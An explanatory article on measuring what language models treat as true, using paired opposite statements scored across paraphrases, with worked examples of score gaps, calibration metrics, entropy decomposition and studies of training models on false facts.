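# Measuring a language model's beliefs with paired opposite statements and paraphrases

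## What it means to measure a language model's beliefs

A paired probe, or contrastive probe, tests what a language model treats as true. A researcher writes two sentences that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the claim, such as "lead is heavier than water" and "lead is lighter than water", and has the model score both. Many pairs use opposite relational words, such as "before" and "after" or "increases" and "decreases". The researcher then repeats the comparison over many rewordings of the claim. Some researchers interpret the average difference between the two scores, called the score gap, as the strength of a belief. They interpret the paraphrase spread, which is how much the gap varies across rewordings, as a sign of how consistent the belief is. Others think one or both interpretations are mistaken.

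### Probabilities for tokens and sentences

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To score an existing sentence, the researcher feeds it to the model and records, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next.

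Multiplying those probabilities together gives the probability of the whole sentence. Jurafsky and Martin's *N-gram Language Models* (2026) includes an example from a simple model of the questions people put to a restaurant guide. For the sentence "I want English food", the model assigns 0.25 to "I" as the first word, 0.33 to "want" after "I", 0.0011 to "English" after "want", 0.5 to "food" after "English", and 0.68 to the sentence ending after "food". The product is about 0.000031. This model uses only the previous word to predict the next one, while a large language model uses all the preceding text, but the multiplication is the same.

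Products like this quickly become very small, so researchers add the logarithms of the numbers instead of multiplying the numbers themselves. The natural logs of the five numbers are −1.39, −1.11, −6.81, −0.69 and −0.39, and they add up to −10.39. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the sentence. One unusual word, "English", accounts for about two thirds of the total. No step in the calculation measures whether the sentence is true.

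The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39, while a probability of 0.5 means log-odds of zero. Subtracting one log-probability from another also gives the logarithm of a ratio. If the log-probability of "lead is heavier than water" is 1.39 higher than that of "lead is lighter than water", the model gives the first sentence four times the probability of the second. This ratio converts to 80% confidence that lead is heavier only if we assume that the model could produce no other sentences. In fact, the two sentences together get a tiny share of the model's probability, and the rest is spread across all the other sentences it could have produced.

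### What "belief" means here

Researchers in this field mostly use "belief" to mean a measurable preference between competing claims, without taking a position on inner experience. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) define beliefs as "learned preferences between competing factual alternatives" and measure them by the difference in log-probability between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. By this definition, a model believes that Paris is the capital of France if, when asked for the capital, it assigns a higher probability to "Paris" than to "Marseille".

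In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) borrow a similarly thin notion of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett argued that we might as well call a raccoon's informational state a belief, since we will use it to predict the animal's behaviour in the same way whatever we call it. Hase and his co-authors also prefer "belief" to "knowledge" because, on the traditional account, knowledge must be true and justified.

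Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a language model could have beliefs even if all it does is predict the next token. They say that critics who deny this confuse a system's goal with its means of reaching that goal. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans keep track of the truth, at least some of the time, as a by-product. A model might likewise keep track of the truth because doing so helps it predict text. This argument shows only that beliefs are possible, and Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that models may turn out to have none.

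Belief can be all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) connects the two through the Lockean thesis, the philosophical view that believing a claim means giving it a probability above some threshold. It also measures stability: a stable belief stays above the threshold when the model takes into account other claims that it does not reject. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) similarly distinguishes the content of a belief from the weight of evidence behind it. In one experiment, the researchers induced a prediction by directly altering a model's internal activations instead of showing it a record of outcomes. In two models with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), sixteen observations were enough to undo the prediction, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. A single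 belief score therefore does not measure how easily new evidence would change the belief.

Belief is also distinct from assertion and from truth. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true at once, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, because asserting something implies that you believe it. A pupil who reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet isn't asserting it, so the reading doesn't imply that the pupil believes it.

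Text from a language model raises the same difficulty. A model that continues a flat-earth pamphlet with more flat-earth claims is predicting the pamphlet well, and it would be rash to infer from them what it believes about the Earth's shape. A real preference can also be incorrect. Churina and colleagues continued training models on text about a small set of facts, and when at least nine in ten of the training examples gave the false version, the models came to prefer the false answer in more than 55% of cases. These preferences are false beliefs in the sense defined above.

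### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling something inside a model a representation of belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it should be right reasonably often on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it should roughly obey the rules of logic and probability, and give the same verdict on sentences that mean the same thing.
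- Uniformity: it should work the same way across subjects, so that a method developed on the locations of cities also works on the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model should draw on it in deciding what to output.

They wrote these criteria for internal representations, which researchers try to decode from a model's activations, and they doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs. Researchers can test which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is true. A language model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about winning it. The same doubt applies to a paired probe, because the probe relies on the model's scores for text, which are a form of behaviour.

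Even so, the criteria help show what such a probe can test. Comparing a claim with its opposite over many rewordings mainly tests coherence, which Herrmann and Levinstein consider too weak by itself. Being believed by most Westerners is also a fairly coherent property, so a method that tracked it could pass the test without measuring what the model takes to be true.

### Confidence and correctness

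Coherence is how consistent a model's probabilities are with one another, while calibration is how closely they match how often the model is right. If a model is calibrated, about 90% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 90% are right. The definition comes from forecasting, and *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) applies it to a model's confidence in its own answers.

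Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. We sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 60 answers and gets 80% of them right, and assigns 60% confidence to 40 others and gets 60% of them right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

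The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability assigned to each claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.8 gives a squared difference of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is false.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often you win, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairings, and AUROC is 0.75.

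These measures can give very different results for the same model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.5 (counting ties as half a win), and its Brier score is 0.21. A model can also rank its answers well but be poorly calibrated. Adding 0.1 to every confidence in the four-answer example would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.75. Similarly, paraphrase spread, which is not a probability, could rank answers well without indicating what percentage to attach to them.

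The result also depends on the readout, the method used to get a probability from the model. Researchers can use the score of a whole sentence, the probability of the first token of an answer, a number the model outputs when prompted for a probability, or the frequency of an answer over repeated samples. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse.

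### Why one question was not enough

Early tests of factual knowledge in language models often used only one wording for each question. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether models gave the same answer when the wording changed. They built ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence templates for 38 relations, such as the one between a television programme and the channel that first showed it. "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on" use two templates for that relation, and the model fills in the blank at the end. Consistency is the share of template pairs on which the model gives the same answer, right or wrong.

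Models at the time did poorly, even though they only had to choose from a list of possible answers. The most consistent, BERT-large, gave matching answers on 61.1% of pairs. It got 48.1% of the facts right when tested with one template per relation but only 29.5% right on every template, a gap that a test with a single wording would have missed.

Hase and his co-authors found much the same that year, with models of about 100 million parameters that they had trained further for question answering. Paraphrase consistency was 69.5% on one dataset, zsRE, and 25.8% on another, Wikidata5m. The Wikidata5m figure may be low partly because a question can have several right answers (one asks which award a chemist received), and two different right answers would count as a disagreement. The more suggestive result is that, on zsRE, consistency was 91.8% when the model's original answer was right and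 61.4% when it was wrong.

These models were small and have long been superseded. *RoParQ* (2025) ran paraphrase tests on Llama-3.1-405B, which has about four thousand times as many parameters as the models Hase's group used. The percentages from 2021 are no guide to current systems. Researchers still ask models the same question in many wordings, and they still have two disagreements about what the results mean.

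Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out that the probability of a string depends on its message as well as its form. A good model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", because people are more likely to say it. A paired probe keeps most of the wording fixed in the hope that only the claim varies. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining gap between the two statements' scores reflects how likely the claim is to be true or just how likely people are to write it that way.

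Judging by the zsRE figures, a model whose answer changes little across rewordings is more likely to be right. But Elazar and colleagues also scored a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each relation, and it was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. The spread doesn't reveal a shared bias, which is an error that shifts the answers to every rewording in the same direction. Whether a small spread is a reason for confidence therefore depends on how often real models make such errors.

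## How paired probes are built and scored across paraphrases

### Choosing the claim and the opposing words

A paired probe needs a claim that is clearly true or false. Churina and colleagues took theirs from a published set of general-knowledge questions and dropped any that were vague or depended on context. GPT-5 proposed the wrong answers, and the researchers checked by hand that these were credible but not easily confused with the right ones. Even a simple claim may need more precise wording. "Lead is heavier than water" is true of equal volumes, but a lead fishing weight is lighter than a bathtub of water, so it is clearer to write "A litre of lead is heavier than a litre of water".

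The researcher then picks the opposing words and must keep the rest of the wording the same, because much besides truth affects a sentence's probability. Hu and colleagues tested 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found that probability poorly separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the sentences are not paired. It is unlikely to separate true from false sentences any better. For example, a model could well assign a higher probability to "Lead is lighter than water" than to a true sentence about a rare mineral.

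Some opposites cover every possibility. A whole number is either odd or even, so if a model gives "even" a probability of 10%, the other 90% must belong to "odd". In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) built 24 miniature worlds from opposites like these. In some, a switch is on or off, or one event comes strictly before or after another. In others, a token is red or blue, which works only because the description of the world allows no other colours. They used a program to check that exactly one description in each pair had to be true.

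Many pairs of opposites leave out a third possibility. "Heavier" and "lighter" leave out equal weight, and "increases" and "decreases" leave out "has no effect", which is often the most likely outcome in medicine. Suppose a model gives a 15% probability to a drug raising blood pressure, 5% to the drug lowering it and 80% to no effect, and its sentence scores match these probabilities perfectly. "Raises" is three times as probable as "lowers", so converting that ratio as if there were no third option gives "raises" 75%, although the model gives it only 15%. The low score for "lowers" is mostly evidence for "has no effect".

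If both opposite statements could be false, a researcher can score a third sentence for the middle case or use an exhaustive pair, such as "heavier than" and "no heavier than". Otherwise the gap shows only which of the two claims the model scores higher.

Probability words have a similar problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares the percentages that people and 19 language models attach to pairs such as "likely" and "unlikely". If the two words were exact complements, their percentages would add up to 100. Neither people's percentages nor the models' do, although the models' come closer.

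### An opposite word or "not"

Inserting "not" produces an exhaustive opposite for almost any claim. "Lead is not heavier than water" covers both the case where lead is lighter and the case where they weigh the same. But the two sentences then differ in length, and only one is negated. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, cite an estimate that only about 9% of sentences in Wikipedia contain a negation. A model trained on such text may give the negated sentence a low score regardless of what the sentence claims.

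Negated sentences also tend to imply more than they assert. Tan and Blanco's example is "John wasn't famous prior to his TV appearance", which implies that the appearance made him famous. Similarly, people seldom write that lead is not lighter than water unless somebody has suggested that it is.

Models also handle "not" unreliably. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then negated versions of the same questions. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Repetition was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was higher. These were open questions, and "What is not the capital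 of Spain?" is an odd thing to ask, so the percentages don't carry over to sentence scores. But if sentence scores behave similarly, a probe built on "not" would understate the gap most for the facts on which a model's confidence is highest.

Whether an opposite word works better than explicit negation can depend on the model. Imel and Qi tried both on three small models and found that explicit negation made the answers to a claim and its opposite less consistent with each other for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, but more consistent for Gemma-3-4B. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares two ways of excluding one of three labels, by negating it or by naming the other two joined by "or". Qwen3.8-27B gave the two wordings probabilities that differed by 0.106 on average. It seems safest to use an exhaustive opposite word where the language has one and to run both versions where it doesn't.

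A researcher can also reverse some claims by swapping the two things they mention. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) uses pairs such as "The wheel is a part of the car" and "The car is a part of the wheel". Both sentences contain the same words, so a model's general preference for common words affects the scores less. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) points out that when a pair differs by one word, the more frequent word can score higher regardless of context. Some researchers correct their scores for this. Swapping works only for relations with a direction. It makes "lead is heavier than water" false but leaves "lead is different from water" true.

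### Writing and checking the paraphrases

Each paraphrase is a template that accepts either of the two opposing words, so every rewording yields a complete pair. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) compiled three templates for each of the 60 relations in *BEAR*, a test of factual knowledge. They took some from an older dataset, had GPT-4 suggest others and chose the best by hand. Then they filled each template with five random examples and had GPT-4 check the grammar. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) extended the set to five per relation by giving ChatGPT the existing three and asking for two more that were simple and had the same meaning.

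It is easier to check that paraphrases are grammatical than that they mean the same thing. In *BEAR*, one template asks for a country's capital and another for its seat of government, but these can be different cities, as with Amsterdam and The Hague in the Netherlands. BERT-base, a small model from 2018, was about 80% less accurate with the seat-of-government wording. Wiland and colleagues note that too few countries have two such cities to explain a drop that large, and the accuracy of Llama 2 models didn't drop. Still, the correct answer does change for those few countries, so a researcher who treats the templates as equivalent would count a model that answers both correctly as inconsistent.

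Paraphrases can vary in style and format as well as vocabulary. Churina and colleagues expanded 212 items into 147,884 instances, with styles ranging from social media posts to academic prose and formats including direct questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. A wider range makes the test harder, but it also makes the spread depend more on the researcher's choices, since five near-copies of a sentence will almost always produce a smaller spread than five different formats.

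One useful kind of paraphrase swaps the two things being compared and replaces the comparing word with its opposite. "Lead is heavier than water" and "water is lighter than lead" make the same claim, but the correct word is "heavier" in the first and "lighter" in the second. If a model favours the word "heavier" by a fixed amount, that preference raises the score gap for the first wording and lowers it by the same amount for the second, so it cancels out in the average. It still affects the spread of the gaps unless the researcher averages the two gaps from each set of reversed wordings before calculating the spread.

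### Choosing a readout

Sentence scores require access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. They also depend on everything else that makes a sentence probable, not just the claim. A common alternative is to show the model the claim and measure the probability it assigns to a next token such as "True" or "False". *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) compares the surprisal (negative log-probability) of the two answers and also measures the probabilities of the numbers on rating scales. Katz suggests that a larger difference in surprisal may indicate a stronger preference but leaves the question open.

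With this method, part of the probability may go to variants of an answer, such as "true" without the capital letter, or to other text. The researcher therefore has to add up the probabilities of each answer's variants and rescale the two totals so they sum to 1. If "True" and its variants get 0.45 and "False" and its variants get 0.15, the rescaled probability of "True" is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. When the two answers together get very little probability, the rescaled number means almost nothing, because the model would probably have produced some other text.

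A simpler method is to ask the model to state a probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from many different responses, then tests how well a single stated probability can replace them. The stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance for the best models but was a much poorer summary for weak ones. The remaining option, sampling answers repeatedly and counting them, works with any model, but five samples can only give probabilities in steps of 20 percentage points.

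Readouts that look equivalent can give different results. *Beyond Calibration* asks about three labels in separate yes/no questions and again as a single choice among the three. The two sets of answers from Qwen3.8-27B differed by 0.085, even after the yes/no probabilities were rescaled to sum to one. A study needs to use the same readout for every paraphrase, or it would count such differences as paraphrase spread.

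### Swapping the order of the answer options

When a model chooses between lettered options, it may favour one letter whatever that option says. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, a set of tests of how models update their beliefs as evidence comes in, correct for this by counterbalancing. In one test, a model sees a series of flips of a coin with an unknown bias and has to predict the next flip by answering A or B. The researchers put the question twice, first with A for heads and B for tails and then with the letters exchanged. They average the two probabilities of heads:

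p(heads) = ½ × [p₁(A) + p₂(B)]

Suppose the model gives heads a probability of 80% when it is option A and 60% when it is option B, for an average of 70%. To measure the model's preference for the letter A, the researchers average the probability of option A over both versions and subtract one half. Option A is tails in the second version and gets 40%, so the result is (0.80 + 0.40)/2 − 0.50 = 0.10. On average, the model gives option A ten percentage points more than its content warrants.

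The correction works because the probabilities of the two options add up to one, so whatever the bias adds to A's probability it takes away from B's. Heads appears once in each position, so the two errors cancel. With more options, Samanta and colleagues rotate the list so that every option appears once in every position. Five options then need five questions instead of the 120 needed to cover every order.

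The cancellation is exact only if position shifts the probability by a fixed amount, and this can't hold close to 0 or 1. If a model's unbiased probability for heads is 95%, for example, making heads option A can't add 10 percentage points. Suppose instead that position shifts the log-odds by 1.5 in either direction and the unbiased probability is 90%. The model will then give heads 98% in one position and 67% in the other, which average to 82%. Averaging the log-odds would recover the 90%. The *BayesBench* method is therefore likely to understate strong beliefs when position bias is large, although it still removes any advantage one answer gets from its letter.

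Answer order has to be counterbalanced within each paraphrase before the spread across paraphrases is calculated. If half of the paraphrases put the true answer first and half put it second, the spread will include the model's preference for a letter as well as any sensitivity to wording.

### Calculating the score gap

For a sentence readout, the score gap g is the log-probability of the positive version, s₊, minus that of the negative version, s₋:

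g = log p(s₊) − log p(s₋)

Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the terms for the shared words before the opposing word, such as "lead is" in "lead is heavier than water", cancel. The model then scores "heavier" or "lighter" before it has reached "water". Much of what it has learned about this comparison can therefore affect the gap only through the last word, since "water" may be more probable after "lead is heavier than" than after "lead is lighter than". A template such as "compared with water, lead is heavier" puts the opposing word last, so the model has seen both materials before it scores that word.

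The formula 1/(1 + e^(−g)) turns the gap, g, into a probability. It is the two-option case of the softmax function, which Kissling and colleagues use to turn the scores of several candidate answers into probabilities that add up to one. The conversion assumes that one of the two versions must appear.

Some researchers divide each log-probability by the number of tokens, n₊ or n₋, before subtracting:

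g(normalised) = log p(s₊)/n₊ − log p(s₋)/n₋

Dividing a sentence's total log-probability by its number of tokens is meant to avoid penalising longer sentences, but it can overcompensate. Wiland and colleagues give the example of "souvenir", which some models split into "so", "uven" and "ir". After the first two pieces, the third is almost certain, so its log-probability is close to zero and raises the average. "Souvenir" can then score higher than the single-token word "gift" even when "gift" is more probable. They found that averages gave lower accuracy than sums, and they recommend using sums.

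Kissling and colleagues also chose sums, because averages improved calibration but reduced accuracy too much. Dividing by length shrinks the gap and pulls the probability towards 50%. A gap of 1.6 between two eight-token sentences corresponds to a probability of 83%, but dividing the gap by eight gives 0.2, which corresponds to 55%. This can make a model that is often wrong look better calibrated, but it makes a model that is usually right look too unsure. If both versions have the same number of tokens, normalising doesn't change which one scores higher. The simplest approach is to choose opposing words of equal length in tokens and use the sum.

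### Combining the paraphrases

With K paraphrases, the researcher has K gaps, g₁ to g_K. Their mean measures strength:

mean = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)/K

The standard deviation measures spread. It is the square root of the sum of squared distances from the mean, divided by K − 1:

standard deviation = √[Σ(g_k − mean)²/(K − 1)]

Sign agreement is the share of gaps that have the same sign as the mean gap. It shows how often the model prefers the same version, regardless of how strongly.

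An invented example is the claim that the human hand has an odd number of bones (it has 27). Replacing "odd" with "even" gives the opposite statement. The number must be one or the other, and both words follow "an", so no other word has to change.

| Wording | Score gap | Probability of "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| The human hand has an odd/even number of bones. | 2.1 | 0.891 |
| The number of bones in the human hand is odd/even. | 1.6 | 0.832 |
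| Count the bones in a human hand and you get an odd/even number. | 2.4 | 0.917 |
| Bones in the human hand: an odd/even total. | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| The bones of the human hand add up to an odd/even number. | 1.6 | 0.832 |
| Mean | 1.6 | 0.809 |

The mean gap of 1.6 corresponds to a probability of 0.83, and all five gaps have the same sign. The gaps differ from the mean by 0.5, 0, 0.8, −1.3 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 2.58. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.80. Most of this spread comes from the clipped fourth wording, which accounts for about two thirds of the sum of squares.

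Averaging the five probabilities instead of the five gaps gives 0.81. The two results differ because the conversion from gap to probability flattens as it approaches 1. Raising the gap from 1.6 to 2.4 adds less than 0.09 to the probability, while lowering it from 1.6 to 0.3 subtracts almost 0.26. The weak wording therefore lowers the average probability more than it lowers the probability computed from the average gap.

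The 0.83 describes the model's typical preference, averaged in log-odds. The 0.81 is the expected probability from picking one of the five wordings at random. The two are close here but can differ much more. If the third gap were 12 instead of 2.4, the mean gap would rise to 3.52, which corresponds to a probability of 0.97, while the averaged probability would rise only to 0.83. A single extreme wording can dominate the mean gap, but it can't raise the average of five probabilities by more than 0.2.

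### Separating doubt from inconsistency

Much of this design follows *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which gave 28 language models a survey of 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 of the scenarios, one action was clearly better, such as dealing cards fairly instead of from the bottom of the deck. The other 680 were dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die.

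The researchers put each scenario in six forms, using three templates with the two actions in both orders. In one template the model answered A or B, in another it repeated the action it preferred, and in the third it answered a yes/no question comparing the two actions. Many models did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers sampled five answers per form for the clear scenarios and ten for the dilemmas, and used rules to match each answer to an action. They then averaged the frequencies over the six forms with equal weight.

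An averaged answer close to 50% can arise in two ways. The model may be unsure in every form, or it may be sure in each form but give different answers. Scherrer and colleagues separate these with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and 0.693 nats when the two are equally probable. The entropy of the averaged answer splits exactly into two parts:

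H(average answer) = average of H within each phrasing + Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the answers to the different phrasings lie from their average. If p_k is the probability for phrasing k and p̄ is the average probability, the divergence is the average over all phrasings of p_k ln(p_k/p̄) + (1 − p_k) ln[(1 − p_k)/(1 − p̄)]. Writing the logarithms as differences shows that this equals the entropy of the average minus the average entropy. The divergence is zero if every phrasing gets the same probability.

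In the example of the bones, the averaged probability of 0.809 has an entropy of 0.4873 nats. The entropies of the five separate answers are 0.3446, 0.4527, 0.2865, 0.6820 and 0.4527, with an average of 0.4437. The divergence is the remaining 0.0436:

0.4873 = 0.4437 + 0.0436

About 91% of the uncertainty lies within individual phrasings, and 9% comes from differences between them. Suppose a second model had gaps of 4.8, 3.9, −1.0, 2.3 and −2.0. Its mean gap is also 1.6, which again converts to a probability of 0.83, but the standard deviation is 2.99 and only three of the five signs agree with the mean. Its averaged probability is 0.65, and the entropy of 0.6451 nats splits into 0.2795 within phrasings and 0.3656 between them. On most individual wordings, this model's probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the first model's, but which statement it favors depends on the wording.

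Scherrer and colleagues found two reasons for uncertain averaged answers among the smallest models in their survey. In the clear scenarios, three small OpenAI models (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001) gave confident answers that changed with the template and the order of the options, so their averages were uncertain. Google's flan-t5-small and two small bloomz models also had uncertain averages, but their answers were uncertain in every form of the question, a difference the average alone would not have shown.

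The survey reports consistency as one minus the divergence, and sets thresholds of 0.6 for consistency and 0.7 for the average entropy within a phrasing. Both thresholds are in bits (base-2 logarithms), and an entropy of 0.7 bits corresponds to a split of roughly 80 to 20. The first model in the bones example has an average entropy of 0.64 bits and a consistency of 0.94, so it would count as both certain and consistent.

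Sampling also adds some inconsistency. If a model's true probability is 80% in every form, the frequency over five samples will vary from form to form with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. Some of the divergence in the clear scenarios must therefore be sampling noise. Using token probabilities instead of samples avoids this noise, and taking more samples reduces it.

### Reporting strength and spread separately

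Dividing the mean gap by its standard deviation gives a single score, but it hides how close a model is to indifferent. In the bones example the ratio is 2.0. A model with a mean gap of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.08 has the same ratio, although its probability is only 54% and it is consistently close to indifferent. The combined score also assumes that a small spread should raise confidence in the answer, which is disputed and which the evidence has not yet settled.

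A small spread in overall accuracy doesn't show that a model's individual answers were stable across paraphrases. *BEAR* reports each model's accuracy with its variation over the three templates, and for Llama-2-13b the figure is 66.9% plus or minus 1.0 points. A model could get different facts right with each template and still have almost the same total. Only a spread calculated for each claim, before averaging over claims, can reveal this.

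Every average also depends on how much weight each wording gets. Scherrer and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often users use each wording, so the analyst has to choose the weights, and different weights can lead to different conclusions. In the bones example, counting the clipped fourth wording twice would lower the mean gap from 1.6 to 1.38.

Which model is more consistent can depend on the measure of spread. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares models' answers to paraphrases of the same sentence, using both the divergence and the correlation between the answer probabilities. Qwen-7b-base had a fairly high divergence, above 0.5, which suggests it was sensitive to rewording. But it also had the highest correlation, above 0.7, while the other models averaged less than 0.2. Correlation can stay high when the probabilities change a lot but keep their relative order, so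 a report of low or high spread needs to include the measure used.

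## The view that the score gap shows how strongly a model believes a claim

### Belief as a graded preference

If a belief is a learned preference between rival claims, as Churina and colleagues define it, then the score gap measures belief almost by definition. That alone doesn't make it a useful measure. If we defined wealth as the weight of a person's wallet, we could measure it to the nearest gram and still know very little about what the person can afford. Supporters of the score gap also need to show that it changes when a model learns something different and that it helps predict what the model does.

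These requirements fit accounts of belief that look at what a system does. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a behaviourist definition, close to one by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs the claim, or text that agrees with it, in reply to direct questions. Interpretationism is stricter. As the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman put it, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, takes a similarly practical approach and looks for the high-level descriptions that best fit how models make decisions and draw inferences from evidence.

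A graded measure can also detect changes that don't affect which version of a claim scores higher. If the gap falls from 4 to 0.5, the same version still scores higher, but the odds have dropped from about 55 to 1 to less than 2 to 1.

### Teaching a model something false

To test whether the gap changes with extra training, Churina and colleagues trained models further on a mixture of facts and false versions of the same facts. They used four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, ranging from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The training text covered 52 of their 212 items. For the question of which animal runs fastest, for example, the true answer is the cheetah and the false answer is the tiger. False versions made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the text, and each run lasted about 12,000 steps.

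They had the models answer questions and sorted the answers into correct, false and ambiguous, where "ambiguous" answers match neither the true answer nor the false one. They also calculated the score gap between the true and false answers, where a positive gap favours the true one. The gaps in the table are for the 3-billion-parameter model at the end of training and use only the first token of each answer.

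| False share of training text | False answers, all four sizes | Average gap, 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 |

A gap of −1.5 means the false answer is about 4.5 times as probable as the true one, and a gap of −7.3 means it is about 1,500 times as probable. The largest model had the highest rate of false answers, about 64%. As the false share rose, both measures moved in the direction that a measure of belief should.

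However, the average gap doesn't always match the answers the models give. With half of the text false, the average gap favoured the false answer, but the models gave that answer less than a third of the time. Gaps varied between items, with standard deviations of about 3 to 6, so a minority of very negative gaps could have made the average negative. With 10% false text, the average was well above zero even though the 3-billion-parameter model gave false answers to 8% of the questions.

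The share of ambiguous answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35%. Churina and colleagues conclude that the false text replaced the models' beliefs rather than just making the models less certain. The ambiguous answers are weak evidence for this, because an unsure model could split its answers evenly between true and false and give no ambiguous ones. The gaps are better evidence. They would have moved towards zero if the models had only become unsure, but with entirely false text the median gap fell to −9.75.

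The share of items on which a model preferred the false answer also tended to stay level for long stretches and then jump. With entirely false text, the average gap in the 3-billion-parameter model was +0.5 after 100 steps, −4.8 after 1,161 and −7.3 after 11,610, so about two thirds of the fall came in the first tenth of training. With half of the text false, the average moved more slowly and had reached only −0.6 by the middle of the run. The model's preferences on individual facts could still have changed abruptly, since abrupt changes at different times can produce a smooth average.

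These results don settle whether the gap measures belief, because the experiment taught falsehoods by making them more frequent. It can't by itself distinguish a change in what the model treats as true from a change in what text it expects. If every fact had the same mixture, a model that only learned how often each version appeared in the new text would have a gap of +2.2 with 10% false text, zero with 50% and −2.2 with 90%. The measured gaps are further from zero, but they come in the same order.

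Churina and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens without dividing by the number of tokens. This usually puts longer answers at a disadvantage, although they describe it as making answers of different lengths comparable. The problem is probably small here, because only a few answers have more than one token. It also matters less when measuring how the gap changes during training than when measuring a single gap. If "narcolepsy" has more tokens than "insomnia", it has more both before and after training, so much of the disadvantage cancels when we subtract one gap from the other.

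### How far the new preference spreads

A belief should show up in more than one form of question. Churina and colleagues give the example of the rubber object that hockey players hit, which is a puck in the true version and a ball in the false one. They compared a model's answers in ten formats before the extra training and at the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) where its answer had flipped. At that checkpoint, five answers mentioned a ball, four still described or named a disc, and one was a meaningless fragment. Even before the extra training, the model wrongly answered "no" when asked whether a puck is the object that players hit, and it picked "hockey stick" in a multiple-choice version that didn't offer it. So a gap measured in one format would have been a poor predictor of the model's answers in the others.

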